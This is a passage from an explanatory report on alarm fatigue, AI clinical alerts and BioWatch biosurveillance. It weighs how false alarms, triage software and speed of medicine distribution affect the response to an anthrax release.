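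| Ward, 0–29 | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| Ward, 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 or more such alarms, but the slowest quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer, compared with 18 minutes or longer after few alarms. The median does not show these long delays, which are the most likely to harm a patient. The top categories contain only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, so a few patients may account for much of the effect. The researchers also could not adjust for workload, and a nurse busy with another child will respond slowly however much she trusts the monitor.

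Bonafide, Localio and colleagues filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Nurses took more than ten minutes to respond on average, and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable (AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017)). But 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute (HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017)). The hospital's summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, suggests that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

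A slow average response can therefore reflect good judgement. But fifty cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of a few percent, and other findings suggest fatigue. Nurses responded more slowly with each hour of a shift and faster when they had only one patient, which fits overload. Those with less than a year's experience were faster than their colleagues, which fits learned distrust, although experienced nurses may be better at recognising harmless alarms. Nurses also know the patient and can see the type of alarm, while an epidemiologist looking at an unexplained rise in fever visits has fewer clues.

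### AI alerts for sepsis and cardiac arrest

Many hospitals now add predictive alerts to these monitors, often for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The most widely studied alerts come from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the first version in two emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in three Boston-area hospitals.

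| Model and way of counting | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 2023, sepsis within six hours | 7.6% | 12 |
| Version 2, 2024, one result per hospital stay | 14.5% | 6 |
| Version 2, 2024, every prediction | 4% | 24 |

The last two rows describe the same model and patients. Counting by hospital stay uses only each patient's highest score, whereas clinicians see alerts one at a time. If a hospital bought the model expecting six false alerts for each true one, its staff could get 24. Version 1 also caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and its median lead time was zero. Newer models also produce many false alerts. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* reports a predictive value of 21% at best.

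Tuttle and colleagues studied alerts that the hospitals did not show to staff, so their figures measure the alert burden but not how staff react to it. Interviews provide some evidence of that reaction. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians described dismissing alerts because they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis or had more urgent work. Some of those alerts were presumably correct but came too late to be useful.

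*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes two mechanisms of alert fatigue. Some clinicians had stopped reading alerts, and one said "you just click through them automatically". Others were tired from the effort of interpreting each one. A few had broken the habit after changing roles or making a mistake. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mostly negative effects of alerting in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four.

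An AI system that predicts cardiac arrest has more encouraging results. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 ward admissions triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of these patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of that group and 2.07% of the rest. But the staff's choices determined the groups. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone had reassessed them would presumably count in the second group, which would make responding to alerts look more useful than it was. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a randomised trial that should avoid this problem.

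### Laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms

In the laboratory, researchers can vary an alarm's predictive value while keeping everything else constant. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and the rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

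Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is rarely the best strategy. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and missing a real event is as bad as responding to a false alarm. Someone who responds to a random 25% of alarms is right 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, responding to every alarm may be best.

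Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, who supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing other work. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. They responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all alarms when 70% or more were true. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

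In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm in about eight seconds, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, most participants checked nearly every one. They seemed to fear misses more than false alarms, although both carried the same penalty. The third experiment raised the checking time to about 14 seconds and found much the same result. In the fourth, extra work changed how people responded, so the benefit of a check depends partly on workload.

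These results may not apply to biosurveillance. Participants saw dozens of alarms in under half an hour, and at least one in ten was true. A BioWatch city had a BAR about once every two and a half years, and perhaps one in 310 was real. Laboratory findings also conflict. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds, and some earlier driving studies found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

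### Weather warnings

Weather forecasters also face alarm fatigue among the public, and they issue enough warnings for researchers to study it outside the laboratory. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) summarises three studies with different results. A 2015 telephone interview study found a significant relationship between an area's actual false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that prove false) and people's response to tornado warnings. An experiment found an effect too small to provide evidence that fewer false alarms would increase compliance. A 2019 online survey found no significant relationship.

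The telephone interviews also showed that people define a false alarm in different ways, and that the actual false alarm ratio did not predict the ratio they perceived. A household may count a warning as a false alarm if the tornado touches down ten miles away, even though the forecaster counts it as a success. Learned distrust depends on the household's count, so official statistics may not reflect it.

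*VigiFlood* (2020) surveyed people in a recently flooded area of France about how false alerts affected them. About 18% said they became less vigilant afterwards, 15% said they were never vigilant, and 59% said they always were. After playing a simulation game about flood warnings, 68% said they would always be vigilant. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 people, and they describe intentions rather than behaviour. Overall, the weather studies suggest that false alarms reduce public response modestly, if at all.

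### How cities have treated BioWatch alarms

The Los Angeles Times reported that a false BioWatch alarm in Washington in 2005 led officials to consider closing the National Mall. Health authorities disregarded that alarm and those around the Super Bowl and the party convention mentioned earlier, sometimes after hours of tense deliberation.

These cases are weak evidence of alarm fatigue, because fatigued officials would presumably not have spent hours on the decision. Overload is unlikely because a city averages so few alarms. Distrust is more plausible, since officials could also learn from false alarms elsewhere. But Bayes' rule also justified doubting the alarms, and because none of the 149 BARs came from an attack, every decision to disregard one was correct. The record therefore does not show whether officials were using sound judgement or dismissing alarms out of habit.

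Officials worry about whether they can believe the system and whether the public will believe them after a false alarm. GAO notes that decision makers can have more confidence in a positive result when a system has high specificity. The 2013 National Academies workshop discussed the loss of public trust. The weather studies offer some reassurance here, but an order to take antibiotics or leave a city demands much more of people than a flood warning does. Officials disregarded the best-known BARs, so those cases give no evidence of how residents would react to a second false alarm. The roughly 900 people offered antibiotics after the Pentagon's 2005 mail alarm would have been a good group to ask.

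A direct test of alarm fatigue among officials would compare how quickly they met and what they did after a city's first, second and later BARs. DHS presumably has most of the times this would require, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

### Health departments and syndromic alarms

Stoto wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that too many false events desensitise responders to real ones. He presented this as a known drawback of alarm systems and gave no data from health departments. The common practice of waiting a day or two for a second signal could reflect distrust, but it could equally be a deliberate policy of using the next day's data as a second test.

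Overload is easier to demonstrate because checking a syndromic alarm takes a lot of work. Stoto's example is a hospital that sees 55 patients with flu-like illness when it expects 50. Investigators cannot tell from the data which five are the excess, so they have to look into all 55. New York has written records of only 20 investigations for 236 stomach-illness alarms, which is consistent with staff having to ration this effort, though some checks may have gone unrecorded.

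The closest thing to a documented miss occurred in north-east England in 2013, when analysts judged the alarms for two *Salmonella* outbreaks low risk after seeing similar ones every day. It is unclear whether repetition dulled their attention or the alarms really looked unremarkable. The study of Ontario's health departments in the 2009 pandemic recorded which had response protocols, but a protocol does not show how staff behave after many false alarms in a row.

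Researchers could measure alarm fatigue by planting simulated outbreaks and tracking how staff respond to the alarms. A department could add invented patients to its live data, with the staff's general consent but without telling them the dates, and record who noticed and how long they took. Comparing months with few false alarms to months with many would show how much responses deteriorate.

### Tiers, stated probabilities and second tests

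Evidence on remedies for alarm fatigue is limited even in hospitals. A 2026 review of how intensive care nurses manage alarms, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, found nine eligible studies, including quality improvement projects, surveys and another review.

Tiered alarms reserve the most intrusive signal for the most serious events. The San Francisco monitors already had four levels, from a continuous beep to a silent message, and about 85% of alarms were silent. Staff still heard 187 audible alarms per bed per day, partly because the hospital had turned on the sound for several alarms that the manufacturer had set to silent, including those for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm. Drew and colleagues suggest sounding that alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. A health department could similarly raise one alarm at the start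 of the norovirus season instead of dozens during it, but it would then need another way to notice an unrelated outbreak during the season.

A top tier of alerts can work if those alerts are rare and trustworthy, as the Philadelphia nurses' quick responses to lethal rhythm alarms suggest. But a real event may fall into a lower tier that nobody reads, as could have happened with HealthMap's first Wuhan alert.

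Another remedy is to tell people the probability that an alarm is true. Manzey and colleagues did this before the main trials, but many participants still ignored most alarms, while others matched their response rate to that probability. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people looked for mines in sonar images with the help of software, and only some were told when the software's false alarm rate changed. The rate significantly affected those who had not been told. A department that changes its alarm threshold should therefore probably tell its analysts. For BARs, an honest statement of the probability would be "about one in 310, if our guess about attacks is right". This helps officials decide what to do next but gives them no reason to respond more strongly.

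A second test has the best experimental support, because being able to check alarms nearly removed the cry-wolf effect. But when most alarms were false, participants who could check completed about 19% less of their other work than those in the first experiment. Checking a BAR against new samples and patient data can also take one to two days rather than eight seconds. Faster confirmation might therefore do more to preserve officials' attention than a small improvement in the first test.

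### AI triage and silent misses

AI triage uses software to decide which alarms people see. It addresses overload directly and should also reduce distrust, since a larger share of the remaining alarms will be real. The classifier trained on English alarms and SecureBio's models for sorting reads are both examples.

Triage filters alarms that have already passed a first threshold, so it can discard true alarms but cannot add any. Whether it helps depends on how many real events overloaded staff miss without it. Suppose 10,000 alarms include 10 real events, and tired staff who try to read everything recognise six. If software passes on nine of the real events and 500 false alarms, and staff recognise 95% of the real events they receive, they will find between eight and nine on average. Triage has then reduced both the false alarms staff must read and the real events they miss. If staff had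 been finding all 10 without triage, it would have made detection worse.

The remaining errors are harder to see. A false alarm leaves a record because someone has to investigate it, but when software discards a true alarm, nobody knows there was anything to investigate. In the example, one real event is among about 9,500 discarded alarms, so a supervisor who checked 300 of them at random would have about a 3% chance of finding it.

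Tuttle and colleagues show how a simple rule can cause this. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after one goes off, to spare the staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They attribute the drop to early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis and which mute the alerts nearer the onset. A biosurveillance system that suppressed repeat alarms from one district could fail in the same way if an attack followed a harmless cluster.

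Software trained on analysts' decisions can also learn the habits it should correct. England's classifier was trained this way, so if the analysts had become too quick to dismiss a certain kind of alarm, the classifier would probably dismiss it too, yet look accurate when tested against their decisions.

COMPOSER, the sepsis model evaluated in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, reduces false alarms by labelling cases unlike its training data "indeterminate". This is reasonable for sepsis, which hospitals see every day. In biosurveillance, however, a new pathogen is likely to be among the indeterminate cases, so people need to review those first. Planted test cases, suggested earlier for SecureBio's models, would only partly help with unfamiliar data, because they will mostly resemble threats that someone has already imagined.

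## Models and exercises: from alarm to treatment

Even if officials believe an alarm, it saves nobody until exposed people take medicine. After a BAR, a city has to judge whether the result points to an attack, work out who breathed the agent, bring in supplies and hand them out. Published times exist for only some of these steps.

### The steps after a BAR

A laboratory suspects a problem before it declares a BAR. Screening takes about six hours and confirmatory tests take another two, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. After the declaration, local officials notify DHS and CDC, and the area's BioWatch Advisory Committee holds a call. Its members consider how many filters tested positive and where, the weather, and any BARs in other cities. They ask the police and the FBI about threats or stolen microbes, and hospitals about unusual illness.

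According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the officials must then decide whether the BAR indicates an attack, whether to start giving out medicine and to whom, whether people near the sampler should leave or stay indoors, and what to tell the public. DHS runs the samplers and federal agencies advise, but state and local officials make these decisions.

| Step | Published time | What differs between cities |
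|---|---|---|
| Local assessment | One official takes an extra hour before any national call | The official and the local plan |
| National conference call | Usually 1–2 hours after the local call | How soon the local committee meets |
| More environmental samples and illness data | 1–2 days | Laboratory capacity and staff |
| Growing the organism, to learn whether it is alive and which antibiotics work | No figure | Whether officials wait for it |
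| Delivery from the national stockpile | Federal target of 12 hours after the decision to send it | Local supplies that can cover the gap |
| Handing out medicine | CDC target of 48 hours after the decision to start | Sites, staff and the number of people |

Suppose a sampler needs the full 36 hours, the local assessment takes one hour, the national call comes two hours later, and the city meets the 48-hour target. The last person then gets medicine 87 hours, or about 3.6 days, after the release. If officials first wait one or two days for more data, the total rises to 4.6 to 5.6 days. The assessment and the call account for only three hours, so speeding them up would save little time.

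The 48-hour target may be optimistic. Serving three million people in that time means 62,500 an hour, day and night. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee was uncertain whether health officials could serve even hundreds of thousands that quickly. GAO points out that staff must also choose sites, mobilise the stockpile and track who has received medicine, and that the time needed could vary by jurisdiction.

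### Detection speed and distribution speed

Spending on faster detection can increase deaths if the money comes from distribution. GAO cites a 2005 anthrax model by Lawrence Wein and David Craft, in which an attack detected in 2 days but followed by 10 days of distribution causes more deaths than one detected in 5 days followed by 2 days of distribution.

A simple timeline with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100,000 people breathe in an agent. Without medicine, all of them fall ill, 10,000 a day from day 2 to day 12. Medicine protects anyone who takes it before symptoms begin, and the city hands it out at a steady rate and in random order. The table gives the number who fall ill before their medicine arrives.

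| Days needed to distribute | Distribution starts on day 2 | Distribution starts on day 5 | Illnesses prevented by starting earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 75,500 | 25,500 |
| 30 | 83,300 | 91,800 | 8,500 |

The early start with slow distribution leaves 50,000 people ill, and the late start with fast distribution leaves 40,000, the same ranking as in Wein and Craft's model. The average person waits for half the distribution period, and so gets medicine on day 7 in the first case and day 6 in the second. Cutting a day from detection therefore helps about twice as much as cutting a day from distribution, but a slow city may have many more days of distribution to cut.

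*Modeling the Logistics of Response to Anthrax Bioterrorism* found that better surveillance can reduce deaths significantly only if the community can dispense enough antibiotics, which also fits the last column. In the same model, deaths depend heavily on how many unexposed people ask for medicine. A city that can serve 250,000 people a day needs two days to supply 500,000 exposed people, but eight days if 1.5 million unexposed people also come and staff cannot tell the two groups apart.

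Scientific American reported that in an earlier model by Wein, Craft and Edward Kaplan, a large anthrax release over a city of 11 million killed 123,000 people in the base case, where antibiotics reached affected neighbourhoods up to four days after a diagnosis. With certain precautions, the toll fell to about 1,000. CIDRAP's *Advance distribution of antibiotics called key to combating anthrax attack* reports that the three also recommended vaccinating emergency responders beforehand. Keeping antibiotics in people's homes would remove most of the distribution time, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous, because a single announcement could lead millions of people to take drugs they did not need.

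### Sandia's casualty models

Sandia estimated how many illnesses and deaths a faster detector would prevent, and DHS relied on those estimates to argue for automation. GAO found that the benefit depended strongly on the disease. If an agent takes more than seven days to cause symptoms, a 4-hour detector and a 36-hour detector lead to similar outcomes.

The invented timeline shows the same effect. The next table compares the original disease with one whose symptoms begin between day 8 and day 18, assuming in both cases that distribution begins half a day after detection.

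| Symptoms begin | Days needed to distribute | Ill with a 36-hour detector | Ill with a 4-hour detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 2–12 | 2 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
| Days 2–12 | 10 | 50,000 | 37,600 |
| Days 8–18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Days 8–18 | 10 | 8,000 | 3,600 |

For the slow disease, the faster detector makes no difference if the city distributes medicine in two days, because both alarms leave enough time. It helps somewhat if distribution takes ten days. GAO notes that Sandia's model did not account for medicine working better the sooner people take it, which could make speed matter even for slow diseases.

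The Institute of Medicine committee thought that air sampling might gain more time for diseases with longer incubation periods. This does not contradict Sandia, because the committee was comparing air sampling with waiting for patients to appear. In the timeline, a city that waited for the first cases of the slow disease and began distribution on day 10 would have 30,000 people ill, even if distribution took only two days. An air alarm would therefore help a great deal with such a disease, but getting it 32 hours sooner would add little.

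Many of Sandia's estimates also assume that the network detected the attack, so planners have to multiply them by the chance of detection to find the expected benefit. If an alarm would prevent 30,000 illnesses, a network that detects 80% of attacks prevents 24,000 per attack on average, and one that detects 20% prevents 6,000. GAO warned that readers who overlook this assumption may overestimate the benefit. DHS officials told GAO that the advantages of automation were "common sense", while a CDC official cautioned against using models to judge whether a programme works.

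### Air samplers compared with doctors

The Institute of Medicine committee commissioned a model of an anthrax release to compare detection by air sampling, counts of respiratory visits, and doctors' blood cultures. In highly favourable scenarios, air sampling let a city start antibiotics two to three days sooner than the other two methods. This result also assumes that a sampler detects the release and that the response is quick.

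Counting visits added much less. At a specificity of 90%, visit counts revealed the outbreak before doctors did between 30% and 50% of the time, and treatment started at most half a day earlier on average. The time needed to confirm the alarm could cancel that gain. A preliminary analysis suggested that the gain might reach a day if people who inhaled more spores fell ill sooner.

The committee was much less confident about agents other than anthrax. If doctors can still cure a disease after diagnosis, early warning adds little to survival. If the disease spreads from person to person, early warning could be more valuable because patients can be isolated sooner. Costs also differ greatly between agents. *The Economic Impact of a Bioterrorist Attack* (Kaufmann, Meltzer and Schmid, 1997) estimated losses of $26.2 billion per 100,000 people exposed to anthrax, about 55 times its figure for brucellosis.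 It ranked rapid preventive treatment first among the ways to reduce such losses.

### What exercises and real alarms measured

Exercises could show how long a city really takes to get from alarm to treatment, but the published evidence is poor. The exercise summaries that DHS gave GAO contained no specific response times. In some of the exercises, more than half the jurisdictions still wanted guidance on how to respond to detections. At a Sandia workshop in 2009, public health officials differed over what they would do with the same kinds of information.

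DHS also led a series of large national exercises called TOPOFF. In these, computer models of where the wind had carried a release gave contradictory results, which confused first responders and decision makers. Such disagreement matters because officials use the predicted path to decide who gets medicine first.

Real alarms were a missed chance to measure response times. Cities had handled dozens of BARs by the time of the Institute of Medicine committee's review, but the committee received only one after-action report. It wanted every such report to record when each agency heard of the result, how long the local meeting and national call took to arrange, and what officials decided. These records would have given planners a measured delay for the first few hours, though not for distribution, which no BAR has triggered.

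The worst recorded delay occurred in 2005, when air samples from the National Mall in Washington indicated one of the monitored agents but fell just short of the criteria for a BAR. Local officials learned of the signal four or five days later, from CDC instead of DHS. In the hypothetical timeline, 20,000 to 30,000 people would already have been ill by then. The procedure gives local officials a clear role once there is a BAR, but in this case federal agencies were slow to share an unconfirmed signal with the people who would have had to act on it.

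Authority is also unclear inside buildings. At the National Academies workshop on improving BioWatch, the programme's manager, Michael Walter, asked whom to notify when a building is privately owned and how officials could keep travellers in an airport without being "charged with kidnapping". Declaring a BAR also rests on one person's judgement. Grace Kubin, who directs a Texas state laboratory section, told the workshop that she makes the declaration and has to be able to stand behind it. The 2011 committee had found that some laboratory directors lacked the data on test performance they needed to make that judgement.

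The anthrax letters of 2001 show how much laboratory work can follow an attack. GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003) describes outbreaks concentrated in six locations. In the acute phase, laboratories in the national network processed more than 121,700 specimens, most of them from buildings and other surroundings rather than from patients. The methods for collecting these environmental samples had not been validated, and the committee found in 2011 that there were still no validated methods. An estimate of one or two days for further sampling may therefore be too short for a large release.

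### Graded responses to an uncertain alarm

After a BAR, officials can take cheap, reversible steps first and save expensive ones, such as treating a whole city, until they have better evidence. The earlier rule for setting thresholds supports this approach. If one BAR in about 310 is real, a response is worthwhile when it would prevent a loss more than 310 times its cost. If alerting a city's hospitals costs $50,000, it is justified when it would save more than $15.5 million in a real attack. Handing out antibiotics at a cost of $50 million would have to save more than $15.5 billion.

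| Step | What it gains | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more samples and test filters more often | Evidence about whether the agent is still present and how far it has spread | Laboratory time |
| Ask police and intelligence agencies about threats | A better estimate of the odds | Staff time |
| Alert doctors and laboratories to the disease | Earlier diagnosis of the first patients | Extra tests and possible public worry |
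| Move medicine and prepare distribution sites | A faster start if a patient tests positive | Staff and transport |
| Hand out medicine | Protection before symptoms | Side effects, money and trust |

Even if officials wait for the first patients before taking the last step, as some told the committee they probably would, a BAR can still help. Without an alert, a doctor may send an early patient home with a diagnosis of bronchitis, as happened in 2001. In the invented timeline, if alerted doctors confirm a case on day 3, the city, with its sites ready, can begin distribution half a day later. With two-day distribution, 25,000 people then fall ill, compared with 40,000 if the city starts on day 5. This is worse than the 10,000 for an immediate start on day 2, but officials might be willing to follow this plan.

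The level of response can also depend on the strength of the signal. In the committee's model, a BAR from a single device or one positive blood culture was a "weak" hit, and BARs from several devices or many positive cultures were a "strong" one. A city could prepare for distribution after a weak hit and begin it after a strong one. False alarms would still be possible, because a harmless organism common across a city could set off several samplers at once.

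Similar steps can follow a syndromic alarm. Besides the usual data checks, Sosin and DeThomasis suggest asking the affected hospitals to send their next batch of records early, which can shorten the wait for a second day's count.

A graded response needs agreement beforehand. Colin Stimmler, who worked on preparedness at New York City's health department, told the National Academies workshop that most elected officials want to know whether there is a problem or not. He and David Cullin, of the sensor company FLIR Systems, saw value in early alerts if everyone had agreed on a response plan, but they expected reaching that agreement to take a great deal of work. A city also has to expect news of a medicine shipment to leak and send worried people to hospitals.

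### The 2011 advice and public health capacity

The main advice from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee was to tie BioWatch more closely to the public health system. It considered air sampling and ordinary disease surveillance complementary, since samplers may warn earlier of one kind of attack, while doctors and laboratories can find many more diseases, however people caught them. It called the term "BioWatch Actionable Result" (BAR) misleading because a BAR alone would seldom justify action.

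The committee's first recommendation was that DHS and its partners hold more exercises with local officials, develop fast sampling methods, write specific guidance for decisions after a BAR, keep an expert team on call around the clock, and share lessons from every BAR. The committee also wanted DHS to pay the local costs of running BioWatch. As a model for the guidance, it cited the Postal Service's anthrax detectors. CDC, the Postal Service, and state and local officials had agreed on instructions for those detectors before relying on them. Without such guidance, some cities had been reluctant to accept indoor samplers.

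After 2018, however, DHS left exercises to the jurisdictions. The CDC job cuts of 2025 may also have weakened the response to alarms, because CDC joins the consultation after a BAR and advises on surveillance and laboratory questions. Pkhakadze (2026), in *I worked on the CDC investigation of the anthrax letters*, quotes a veteran of that investigation who sees "recent widening gaps in public health readiness and mitigation". This is an expert's opinion, not an estimate of how much longer a city would now need to distribute medicine.

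Even a small delay could have a large effect. In the invented timeline, a city that starts on day 2 and takes four days instead of two to distribute medicine has 20,000 people ill instead of 10,000. In CIDRAP's *The behind-the-scenes work of protecting World Cup fans from infectious diseases*, Rebecca Katz said that American jurisdictions "are not resourced equally". Texas set up a hotline for the 2026 tournament on which doctors could consult an infectious disease specialist about a worrying patient. A permanent hotline could carry a graded alert after a BAR, but a health department short of staff would struggle to run one.

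### Faster sensors or a faster response

The best argument for faster sensors concerns enclosed places, because people keep entering a contaminated station until someone closes it, while treatment can wait a few hours. Sandia estimated that between 250 and 1,750 subway cars enter one large New York station in five hours, depending on the time and day. Stopping them early would spare passengers from exposure and the city from cleaning the cars. For an airport, Walter cited a national laboratory's finding, from modelling, that officials would need an answer in less than an hour. Generation-3, which was planned to take four to six hours, would have been too slow for that, although it could still have helped a city start treatment sooner.

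False alarms also do the most damage when the response has to be fast. Clearing a building within the hour leaves no time for confirmation, so the first signal has to be trustworthy. Walter considered a false positive worse than a false negative because it could mean shutting an airport, a subway or a whole city. A graded approach may help here too. Changing the ventilation or holding trains for a few minutes is less disruptive than evacuating a terminal, so it can rest on weaker evidence.

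Spending on response has a broader benefit, because distribution sites and trained staff help however an attack is detected and could also be used in a natural epidemic. In the invented timeline without any sampler, a city that begins distribution on day 5 prevents 35,500 illnesses by finishing in two days instead of ten. But only earlier detection can shorten the time before anyone knows about the release.

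The committee valued each life saved at $6.3 million, a DHS figure. At that value, BioWatch would have to save about 13 lives a year on average to cover its annual cost of $80 million. With the earlier guess of one attack in 20 years and an 80% chance of detection, it would have to save about 320 lives per detected attack, which looks achievable for a large anthrax release. If such an attack comes once in 2,000 years, BioWatch would have to save about 32,000. The alarm saves nobody if officials wait for patients and make no preparations in the meantime.

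CNAS (2013) reported that Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, proposed regularly sampling the blood of police officers and firefighters as they come off shift, instead of a costly sensor upgrade. This would avoid alarms from harmless DNA in the air because it would detect actual infections, but it could detect them only after people had been exposed.

Federal announcements in 2026 lean towards detection. DHS wants algorithms that turn sensor data into a "real-time, persistent defensive posture", according to Newsroom America, and the investments that Wilkinson describes are for biosurveillance. Mauroni objects to debating only detectors or only medical response, and would plan for prevention, protection, response and recovery together. The models support him at least on the link between detection and response. A city that needs ten days to hand out medicine would probably gain more from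 distributing it faster than from a faster detector, while a city that can do it in two days has more reason to buy the detector.
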